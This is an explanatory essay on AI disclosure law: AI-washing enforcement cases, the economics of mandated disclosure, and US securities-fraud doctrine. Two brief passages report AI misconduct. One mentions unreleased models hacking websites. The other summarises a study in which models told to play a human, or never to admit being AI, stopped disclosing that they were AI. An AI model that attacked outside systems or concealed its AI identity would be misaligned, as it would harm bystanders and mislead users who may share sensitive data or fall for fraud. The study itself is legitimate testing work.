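# Do disclosure rules about AI protect the people who rely on them?

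## What AI disclosure rules are and whom they are meant to protect

AI disclosure rules are laws about what a firm says, or must say, about the artificial intelligence it sells, uses or builds. Some punish false statements, and others require firms to publish certain facts. The rationale for both is that investors, customers and other people affected by AI systems will make better decisions, or at least lose less, if firms give them true and sufficient information. In the United States, officials mostly apply long-standing fraud and consumer-protection laws to false statements about AI. Most publication requirements are new and vary by place, with California, New York City and the European Union each having their own.

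### Two kinds of rule

The bans usually target AI washing, which means overstating whether, how much or how well a firm uses AI. The name copies "greenwashing", the older term for making false environmental claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) traces both practices to the same cause, which is that outsiders find the claims hard to check. In *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing*, Cohen, Beguiristain and colleagues (2025) write that the term has no precise definition yet, though they use it for claims that misrepresent the existence, extent or efficacy of a firm's AI.

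AI-washing in finance ranges from false claims to selective reporting. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, describes a hedge fund that markets its strategy as "AI-driven" when the system follows simple fixed rules, and banks that sell scripted chatbots as AI. More subtly, a firm may show that its model beat human analysts on past data but omit that the same model failed in live conditions. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment with 401 US respondents, also applies it to firms that use AI and deny it. But hiding AI use is a different kind of wrong from exaggerating it, and the narrower definition keeps them separate.

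An anti-deception rule prohibits false or misleading statements but does not require a firm to say anything. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, told the public between 2019 and 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' data to pick investments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) found that the firm had no such capability, and Delphia settled for $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

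A mandated disclosure is a duty to publish or hand over specified facts. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). A developer that posts nothing breaks this law even if it has misled no one.

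Disclosure mandates and anti-deception rules complement each other. A false statement in a required disclosure can also bring an anti-deception case. A firm that faces only an anti-deception rule can lower its risk by saying less or speaking more vaguely, which a mandate is supposed to prevent. But silence is not always safe for such a firm, because the law of deception also covers misleading omissions.

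Under US securities law, public companies have general duties to disclose material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would consider important. In June 2024 SEC staff said those duties could cover AI, and in December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. Neither was a Commission rule, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

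### How well it works, and whether it is AI at all

Quality disclosure is information on how well an AI system works, such as its tested accuracy or limits. Identity disclosure is a notice that a person is dealing with an AI system or AI-made content. Lawmakers and firms often call both "transparency", but someone who needs one gets little from the other. For example, a patient who reads "you are talking to an AI assistant" learns nothing about how often the assistant gets a dose wrong.

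Telling people that they are dealing with an AI matters most when they could be harmed by mistaking it for a person. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) lists the harms: people share sensitive information they would otherwise withhold, trust advice more than they should, or fall for a fraud. The EU AI Act and California's BOT Act both require this kind of disclosure for this reason.

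For someone deciding whether to buy or invest, how well a product's AI works usually matters more than whether the product uses AI. In 2025, the Department of Justice charged Alberto Saniger, head of the shopping-app company Nate, with fraud. According to Cohen and colleagues, prosecutors allege that Saniger claimed success rates of 93 to 97 per cent for software that almost never completed a purchase by itself, while hundreds of contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so a notice saying only that the product used AI would have helped investors very little. According to Fortune (2026), many AI-washing disputes are no longer about whether the AI exists.

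Some disclosure rules fit neither class. For example, California requires summaries of the data used to train an AI system. These summaries are relevant to copyright and privacy, but only loosely relevant to how well the system works.

### Who relies on the claims, and who enforces the rules

Investors buy shares or entrust savings to an adviser partly because of what a firm says about its technology. If they learn in time that the claims are false, they can sell or stay away. Customers can also go elsewhere. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but according to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's. Subscribers who knew that could have hired a human lawyer instead.

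Other people are assessed by AI systems they did not choose, such as an employer's screening software or a bank's credit model. Velikodny reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has raised alarms about lending algorithms that obscure how the lender reached its decision. Even a clear account of the algorithm is of little use to a rejected borrower who cannot act on it, for example by correcting a record, asking for a human review or suing.

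Another group is bystanders, who don't read the disclosures and have no dealings with the firm. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describes incidents in which AI companies' unreleased models hacked websites. The websites' owners had no particular reason to read a developer's safety documents beforehand. The problem is clearer in an older case outside AI, in which the SEC accused the mining company Vale of misrepresenting the safety of its dams before one collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Velikodny rightly cites the case to show how much investors rely on assurances about technology. But the securities laws protected Vale's shareholders, while the people below the dam needed the dam itself to be safer.

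Four US enforcers do most of the work against false claims:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil cases over statements that mislead investors, and its enforcement director told Reuters in October 2026 that it is examining AI companies' disclosures, according to Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive practices, which the FTC (2025) defines as material representations, omissions or practices likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably.
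- The Department of Justice prosecutes fraud as a crime, so that an executive who lies to investors about AI risks prison.
- State attorneys general enforce state consumer-protection, privacy and professional-licensing laws, which PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes them increasingly applying to AI.

In deception cases all four act chiefly for people who paid or invested. Applicants and bystanders fit those laws badly.

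### Five conditions for direct protection

A disclosure directly protects a person only if five conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the firm makes the disclosure, it is true, it reaches the person, they understand it, and they can act on it.

Firms may fail to make the disclosure, particularly where there is no penalty. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a survey of legislative documents on labelling AI-made content, found 22 that mention no penalty, 13 with fines and eight that treat a breach as a violation of an existing statute. The notice can also be lost when one company builds a model and another puts it into its own phone line or app. Gausen and colleagues note that the second company can leave out the on-screen label.

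They favour a different arrangement, in which the model discloses that it is an AI whenever a user asks. To test current models, they ran 7,000 text and 42,000 voice test cases. Under plain instructions, the models often disclosed that they were AI. The rate dropped substantially when the instructions gave the model a human character to play, and an instruction never to say it was an AI could suppress disclosure almost entirely. The last result matters for fraud because a fraudster would write such an instruction.

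It is harder to check whether a disclosure is true than whether it was made. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from questioning a finished model whether the people whose data went into it consented, or whether the developer paid its data workers what it reported. Inaccuracies in such disclosures may come to light only if a worker or vendor who knows better complains.

Publishing a disclosure does not ensure that it reaches people. A label's effect depends on where it appears on the screen and fades as people get used to seeing it. Even people who notice a disclosure may not understand it. In the best-known case against mandated disclosure in general, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that most people find the large amount of required information neither understandable nor useful.

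The last condition, being able to act, depends partly on the reader's options and partly on whether the rule requires the right fact to be disclosed. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between a law's goal and the facts it requires. For example, a writer who wants to know whether a developer trained on their novel needs a lookup that returns yes or no for that book. The current laws require only general descriptions of the data, so a developer can comply in full without answering the writer's question.

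All five conditions may rarely hold together, even if each holds fairly often. The example below uses invented figures for 10,000 people applying for jobs at firms that must publish the error rate of their screening software. Each rate applies only to the people left in the row above.

| Condition | Invented rate | Applicants left |
|---|---|---|
| The firm publishes the error rate | 80% | 8,000 |
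| The published figure is true | 90% | 7,200 |
| It reaches the applicant | 75% | 5,400 |
| The applicant understands it | 70% | 3,780 |
| The applicant can act on it | 70% | 2,646 |

The product, 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.70, is about 0.26, so the rule directly protects roughly one applicant in four. Even if the firms rewrote the notice so that every applicant who saw it understood it, the final figure would rise only to 3,780. If applicants had no way to act, it would be zero, regardless of the values in the other rows.

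The failures also differ in the harm they can do, which the arithmetic does not show. An applicant who never sees the notice is no worse off than before the law, but the 800 whose prospective employers published a false figure may be worse off if they read, understood and believed it.

### How an unread disclosure might still protect

Disclosure rules can protect people indirectly, even if few of them read the disclosures. One way is through intermediaries, such as analysts, journalists, auditors and regulators, who read disclosures on others' behalf. An analyst who finds a flaw in a company's claims can move the share price for thousands of investors who never opened the filing. The public does not need to see the disclosure for this to work. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that demographic data about the use of AI systems could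 go only to auditors and agencies. The disclosure must still exist and be true, and the intermediary needs the time, skill and standing to act on it.

Deterrence works before anyone hears the false claim, because a firm that expects trouble may decide not to make it. How much trouble it expects depends on the chance of a case as well as the size of the penalty. If the chance were one in ten (an invented figure), a $225,000 penalty like Delphia's would have an expected cost of $22,500, and a firm that weighed only money would make the claim whenever it expected to gain more than that. Lawsuits, legal fees and embarrassment give a firm more to lose, perhaps much more.

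Compensation comes only after people have been harmed. Fortune counts 51 AI-related securities class actions (suits on behalf of many investors) over five years, and a significant majority included allegations that a company had overstated its AI. Filing a suit does not guarantee that investors will be paid, however. To get consumer redress from a court after winning an administrative order, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A civil penalty punishes the firm but compensates people only if the agency passes the money on. DoNotPay's settlement included $193,000 and a notice warning people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features, so those customers received the quality disclosure after they had paid.

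A mandated document can help a claimant get compensation even if no customer opened it, because it records what the firm said and when. It helps less where the claimant must prove reliance, which means having acted on the statement believing it was true.

### The charge of liability theatre

Critics call a disclosure rule "liability theatre" when they think it produces paperwork and penalties without changing what people who rely on AI know, choose or recover. Academic critics use a related term, "transparency-washing". Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zalnieriute for the view that disclosure can serve large technology companies by giving an illusion of substantive change.

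The charge is a strong one, because it is true only if the direct route and all the indirect ones have failed. To prove it, a critic would have to show that hardly anyone reads a notice, that intermediaries don't use it either, that firms make false claims about as often as before, and that injured people get little or nothing back. A defender needs to show only that one route works. The evidence could be an experiment in which people shown a system's error rate stopped following its bad advice, refunds that reached customers, or a finding that firms toned down their claims after a prosecution while similar firms outside the enforcer's reach did not.

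Counts of notices and cases are weak evidence for either side. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline. Fewer cases could mean that firms have become more honest or that the agency is looking less hard, and the law firm's advice to clients was "Lower numbers, not lower risk." Disclosure rules may also protect some groups better than others. A rule that lets analysts catch an inflated claim about hiring software could save investors a lot of money without protecting the job applicants the software rejected.

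## Theory: why disclosure should work and why it often fails

### The market for lemons

The economic case for disclosure rules begins with markets where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as an example. Owners learn over time whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them if that price is too low. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and buyers offer even less.

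Autor's (2004) lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, give a numerical example. Buyers value a good car at $2,000 and a lemon at $1,000, while owners would sell them for $1,600 and $800. If 40 per cent of the cars are lemons, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay up to 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,600, which is just enough to keep the good cars on the market. If half are lemons, a buyer will pay at most $1,500. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, although each is worth $400 more to a buyer than to its owner.

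The market can disappear entirely when there are many grades of car. Akerlof supposed that quality is spread evenly from zero upwards and that buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and ¾*p* to a buyer. Buyers would therefore be overpaying at any price, so no cars are sold.

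Akerlof concluded that the harm from dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. A company that carefully tests its diagnostic AI software, for example, may be unable to charge for the testing if a rival makes the same claims without doing any. Researchers have since built an experimental lemons market for AI systems.

### Unravelling

Sellers of good products can escape the lemons problem if they can prove their quality. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that nearly all sellers would then offer that proof without any law. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, explains that when proof is free, buyers assume that a seller who offers none has the worst product.

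Suppose five companies, A to E, sell transcription software worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a buyer, respectively. Buyers know these values but not which company is which, so they pay any company that stays silent about its software's quality the average value for all the silent companies.

| Companies still silent | Price for a silent company | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $60 | A and B |
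| C, D, E | $40 | C |
| D, E | $30 | D |
| E | $20 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. If it works, a mandate is unnecessary, because E's silence is as informative as a published score.

The result changes if proof costs money. If an independent test costs $15, D would keep $25 by disclosing and $30 by staying silent, so D and E both stay silent. Their silence alone does not justify a mandate. Dranove and Jin cite a proof by the economist Boyan Jovanovic that forcing everyone to disclose wastes resources when cost is the only reason for silence.

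### Where AI products break the argument

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind full unravelling. Quality must lie on a single scale, sellers must know where their product falls on it, and proof must be free. Rival firms must not act strategically. Buyers must all want the same thing, value every improvement, know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI.

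Buyers often cannot verify how well an AI product works. If prosecutors are right about Nate, an investor who tried its app would have seen a completed order whether software or a person had placed it. Sellers may not know either. DoNotPay never tested its chatbot against a human lawyer, so it had no result to disclose. If buyers know that some firms haven't tested their products, they can't conclude that a silent firm's product is the worst, so a firm with a bad result can stay silent and pass as untested.

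Sellers can also choose which benchmark (a standard test for AI models) to publish. Suppose a model scores 60, 70 and 80 on three equally fair tests of the same skill. Publishing only the 80 is truthful but overstates the average by ten points. This will mislead buyers unless they know about the other two tests and allow for them. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem in credit ratings, where issuers who shop among agencies can bias the published ratings upwards even if each agency is unbiased.

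The assumption of a single quality scale also fails, because performance varies with the task. Transcription software may work very well on a lawyer's dictation but poorly on a noisy hospital ward where speakers have strong accents. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and buyers differ in what they want, firms may conceal quality even if disclosure is free. One reason is that informing buyers can intensify price competition.

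Unravelling can fail even in a much simpler market. Since 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona has let restaurants choose whether to publish the letter grade from their hygiene inspection, which is official and easy to read. Restaurants published the grade after only 57.6 per cent of inspections, according to an essay in The Regulatory Review, and 48 per cent of the unpublished grades were As, so a diner who assumed the worst about a silent restaurant would often have been wrong. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of the scheme, suggests that the best restaurants stayed silent to show they didn't need to boast, while those with weaker As and stronger Bs published to stand out.

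A mandate could fix these failures, but it can also change what firms do before they disclose. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a drug company that must publish every finding runs fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer that must publish every safety test has the same reason to run fewer tests. Firms may also improve the aspects of quality they must report and neglect the others, or improve the reported number without improving quality. For example, hospitals with published death rates avoid the sickest patients.

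### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) think disclosure mandates fail for more basic reasons. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they survey evidence from consumer credit, medical consent and contracts, and blame the incentives of lawmakers and firms as well as the limits of readers.

Lawmakers like disclosure because hardly anyone objects to it. Ben-Shahar (2014), summarizing his co-written book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, notes that companies would rather disclose than be regulated and that mandates often pass unopposed. A legislature can therefore respond to a scandal without banning anything or spending much.

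Firms that must disclose often have reasons to obscure the facts, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider put more weight on complexity. Lawmakers struggle to write clear instructions about complicated products, and firms struggle to follow them. Readers then receive complex facts in complex language. Mandates exist because these readers lack expertise, which is also why they can't use what they receive, and many don't want to make the decision at all.

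A better form solves only part of the problem, because each notice competes with all the others for attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of US mortgages in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a clearer loan form that did well in laboratory tests. But borrowers at a real closing receive at least 50 forms, which can exceed a hundred pages in total, and no single agency can reduce that total. They compare attention to a common pasture that each lawmaker overgrazes. AI notices on every chatbot, job application and customer-service line would compete for the same limited attention.

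They would abandon mandated disclosure and often put nothing in its place. They argue that people already get simpler advice from intermediaries, who don't need mandates to do their work. That is plausible for a magazine that can buy a toaster and test it, but much less so for an analyst who wants to know how often a hospital's AI system failed last year, since only the hospital and the vendor may have the records.

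### Replies to the critique

Critics of the book argue that it judges disclosure too narrowly, by whether consumers read and use it. The Regulatory Review essay that reports the Maricopa figures gives several cases in which firms improved without much reaction from customers:

- After Medicare published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the badly rated ones, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers.
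- Large water utilities that had to report contaminants cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent, although their customers could hardly switch supplier.
- Some large companies promised to cut toxic pollution by as much as 90 per cent before the first mandatory reports came out.

These examples support disclosure best because they show it working through the indirect routes. They are not equally strong, since centres rated after an unusually bad year would tend to improve anyway, and a promise to cut pollution is weaker evidence than a measured cut. The cases also involve deaths, contaminants and emissions, which an outsider can measure in the same way at every firm. AI rules that require a general description of a system reveal much less that could embarrass a firm.

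Another essay in The Regulatory Review objects that the book lumps mandated disclosures together with fine print that companies write to protect themselves, such as the iTunes terms and conditions. It cites fuel-economy labels and audited company accounts as mandates that fare better. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb accepts that disclosure rarely teaches people enough to make a careful decision. But some disclosures, such as blunt warnings, aim only to push people in one direction, and those can work without teaching much. Bubb would test each disclosure separately, with no presumption for or against it.

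A third essay in The Regulatory Review agrees that disclosure mostly fails but objects that it is "a fig leaf for not regulating". Perfecting the terms is worth the effort for a firm that makes thousands of sales, but studying them for each purchase isn't worth it for a customer. The essay therefore proposes changing what firms may do to customers and stopping them from using a disclosure to escape liability. This objection matters particularly for compensation. If a vendor can defeat a claim by pointing to a notice that its AI makes mistakes, the injured customer is worse off than if there had been no notice.

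### Restaurant hygiene grades

Both sides of this dispute have cited Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards as a success. In January 1998 the county began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display the card in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but the results had been harder for diners to see.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. Because scores can also rise when inspectors become lenient, Jin and Leslie relied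 on the fall in illness to show that kitchens had become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the hospital result, then extended the data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak across southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently from contaminated eggs at one big ranch. Cases were already falling when the grade cards were introduced. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, and by 20 per cent in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the rest of southern California, they found an equally large "effect", even though those counties had not introduced grade cards.

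Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That explanation is hard to believe. Orange County's salmonella rate had already fallen from 25.5 to 20.3 per 100,000 people between 1995 and 1997, and the spillover there in 1998 would have to be about twice as large as the rule's whole effect in Los Angeles. The 20 per cent figure is not good evidence that disclosure improves health.

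Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the evidence that diners respond to grades still stands. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study in San Francisco, gives it some support. It found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others. But without the hospital result, it is again unclear how much of the rise in Los Angeles scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from generous inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project reports grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A simple grade can therefore change where people eat even if it is a poor guide to their risk.

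The hospital finding had meanwhile influenced policy beyond California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, and officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61 per cent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### When an honest disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested a disclosure that was true, simple and hard to miss. Volunteers estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was high, and in one version the volunteers learned about this incentive.

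The volunteers did not discount the biased advice enough, and the advisers exaggerated more once their conflict of interest was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers felt morally freer to exaggerate after the warning, and that they also inflated their advice to offset the discount they expected. In an invented example, a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser says $20 and the volunteer believes it, an error of $5. With disclosure, the adviser says $25 and the volunteer takes off $3, so the estimate is $22 and the error grows to $7.

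Later experiments differ on how general this result is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure helps most in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Others hold that sanctions, feedback and professional norms reduce the harm outside the laboratory. The result applies most directly to people who recommend AI products for a commission. It applies less to a published error rate, which gives readers a figure to use rather than a reason for suspicion.

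### Cheap to adopt, expensive to make useful

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) apply much of this reasoning to AI law in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They explain why disclosure rules are easy to adopt. To make police disclose their use of facial recognition, lawmakers need only agree that the public should know about it, whereas a ban requires them to agree that its harms outweigh its benefits. Regulators can also demand all "material" information without understanding the technology, and leave firms to collect it.

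It is hard to make a disclosure useful. Guha and colleagues identify two decisions that information about an AI system could change: whether to buy it and, for a user such as a doctor, whether to follow its output. Accuracy and error rates help with both. Information about training data helps less, because researchers still can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from it. For example, Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific text, but the model still produced false scientific claims.

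Disclosure rules stop being cheap once someone has to check what firms disclose. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures to food labels, which many reformers take as a model. In 1994 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry, since regulators rarely tested the food. Finding false AI disclosures would take auditors, whistleblowers and courts. Investors already have analysts to interpret company filings and well-funded shareholders who sue over errors, but few other readers of AI disclosures have such help. Some required information may not exist, such as a reliable forecast of everything a new system will do.

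The US government has had trouble disclosing its own use of AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning of travellers as AI, and added it to the public list only after academics pointed out the omission.

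## Legal doctrine: which false statements about AI count

A company can say something false about its AI without breaking US securities or consumer law. Investors who sue for fraud must show that the statement was material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. They must also show that it was a claim of fact someone could check, since the law allows vague praise, honest opinions and most forecasts, and that the speaker acted knowingly or recklessly, which lawyers call scienter. The FTC has less to prove when it acts for consumers. Courts and agencies developed most of these tests long before companies began making claims about AI.

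### What would matter to a reasonable investor

The standard definition of materiality comes from a lawsuit over a 1969 takeover. National Industries had bought 34 per cent of a company called TSC, and TSC's shareholders had to vote on selling its assets to National. The document the two companies sent them omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court held that the omissions were material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider them important.

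The U.S. Supreme Court, in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), thought this standard too low. It reasoned that managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Critics of mandated disclosure now make a similar complaint. The Court's test requires a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote or, put another way, that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Shareholders don't have to prove that they would have voted differently.

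TSC's shareholders already knew that National owned 34 per cent of the company and had nominated five of its ten directors. They might have learned little more from the chairman's identity, so the Court left the question of whether the omission was material for a trial. Similarly, an investor who has read that staff correct a fifth of an AI system's output may learn little more if the company also discloses the system's accuracy score.

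In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this definition to Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, and explained how to apply it to events that may never happen. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger. Shareholders who sold after the first denial missed an offer of $46 a share. The Court held that the importance of a possible merger depends on its probability and its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

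Suppose a company knows there is a 10 per cent chance that hospitals will reject its new diagnostic AI, which would reduce the company's value by $20 million. The expected loss is 0.10 × $20 million = $2 million. If the company is worth $40 million, that is 5 per cent of its value, and a reasonable investor would probably want to know. If it is worth $10 billion, the expected loss is 0.02 per cent of its value, and a false statement about the hospitals' interest may be immaterial. This calculation is only a guide, because judges weigh the probability and size of a loss without a formula, and the Court set no percentage threshold.

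The Court also rejected the idea that denying a fact makes the fact material. A company can therefore escape liability to investors for a lie about something too small for them to care about.

Basic's shareholders could sue over the denials without having read them. The Court reasoned that the share price in a well-developed market reflects most public information, so people who trade at that price rely indirectly on what the company has said. Courts therefore presume reliance, and an investor who has never read a filing can recover money, unless the company can show, for example, that professional traders already knew the truth. Justice White dissented on this point, objecting that judges had no economists to help them test theories about efficient markets. The presumption is little help to people who invest in a private start-up such as Nate, because no public market sets the price of its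 shares.

According to lawyer Mayme Donohue, SEC chairman Paul Atkins indicated in December 2025 that the same principles cover AI. Velikodny wants the agency to go further and treat every unsubstantiated AI claim as material in itself. That would be hard to reconcile with *Basic*, in which the Court refused to let any single fact determine materiality.

### Vague praise and checkable claims

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Nobody can prove that a company's AI is not "world-class", so investors cannot win a case over the phrase. Many other claims about AI are harder to classify as puffery or fact.

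Upstart, a lending platform, told investors that its AI model had a "significant advantage" over FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, and could respond "very dynamically" to changes in the economy. A federal court in Ohio held that investors could sue over both statements, partly because the complaint alleged that the model lacked these "verifiable advantages", according to *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026). Upstart had tied "significant advantage", which sounds like puffery on its own, to a named rival and a measurable kind of performance.

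In the September 2023 Upstart ruling, the judge found some of the other statements not actionable, according to Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors' AI Suit* (2023). In a second suit, brought in April 2026, a new plaintiff alleges that a later model overreacted to bad economic signals and approved too few borrowers, according to Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026).

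Precise language can be riskier for a company than plain language. General Motors and its self-driving unit, Cruise, had said their cars were "fully driverless" and had reached "Level 4 autonomy", a grade defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" but let those about "Level 4 autonomy" survive the challenge to their falsity. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, think the judge could not tell at that early stage whether the cars met the engineers' criteria. They expect companies to respond with broader, less precise descriptions, and their prediction deserves some weight because they advise companies professionally. Such descriptions would tell readers less, since "Level 4" is more informative than "driverless".

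Calling a product AI is not always puffery either. In 2026 the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many US corporate disputes, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case involving AI claims. According to Bloomberg's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the ruling indicates that a company can be liable if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product. The ruling went further than those in Upstart and Cruise, where the judges had to assume the investors' allegations were true and decided only whether the cases could continue.

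Lewis, Bongiorno and colleagues (2026), in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, explain that to bring a good case, investors must identify a specific, verifiable statement about present conditions, along with internal facts from the same time that contradict it. Outsiders rarely have such facts. Unless a former employee talks or a regulator publishes documents, investors may be unable to bring that case even when the claim was false.

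### Forecasts and opinions

US law gives forecasts special protection because an honest prediction can turn out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 has a "safe harbour" that shields companies from private suits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings. Tesla benefited from it when investors sued over its statements about the timeline, safety and capability of its self-driving technology. According to the Daily Journal, the trial court dismissed the suit, finding that many of the statements were forecasts, puffery or adequately hedged.

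An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025. According to Pao and colleagues, the judges noted that Elon Musk had said people could drive more safely with the technology's help, not that the technology was safer than a human driver. Tesla had also warned that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing, which made it harder to infer that missed deadlines were part of a fraud. A driver might well have missed the judges' distinction in Musk's words.

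The leading case on opinions concerns Omnicare, a pharmacy company that told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. After the government alleged that the company had taken kickbacks, pension funds sued under Section 11, which covers the documents companies file to sell shares to the public and does not require proof of intent. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It gave the example of a chief executive who says "I believe" the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a rival has just released one with a higher resolution.

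An opinion can still lead to liability in several ways:

- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact, as when the chief executive adds that the televisions use a patented technology and they don't.
- It misleads people about its basis. Investors would expect a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" to have made some real legal inquiry, and not to be ignoring its own lawyers' advice.

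The Court added that a company need not mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer objects, the company can give its opinion without reporting the objection. By the same reasoning, an AI company that says "we believe our model is safe" may be misleading investors if it ran no safety tests or if its testers advised against release, but probably not if one tester out of seven had reservations.

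Lower courts also use this reasoning in Rule 10b-5 cases, where hedging helps companies. In August 2025 a federal court in California dismissed a suit against GitLab, which sells software-development tools, over its AI claims. Pao and colleagues attribute the result partly to GitLab's habit of writing "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". The investors' case also had a weakness in its evidence, because none of the three former employees they cited named a feature that had underperformed.

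### Silence and half-truths

Staying silent is usually legally safer than hedging. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency limited the sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5 per cent, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. Its shares fell 41 per cent in 2018 when it announced that customers had contracted for less storage. An investor sued, arguing that an SEC rule required companies to report such known trends.

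In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the company to speak. Rule 10b-5(b) covers lies and half-truths, meaning statements that are accurate as far as they go but leave out something critical. The SEC can still punish a company for omitting a required disclosure, and Section 11 covers required facts missing from the documents used to register shares for sale. But investors suing over an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

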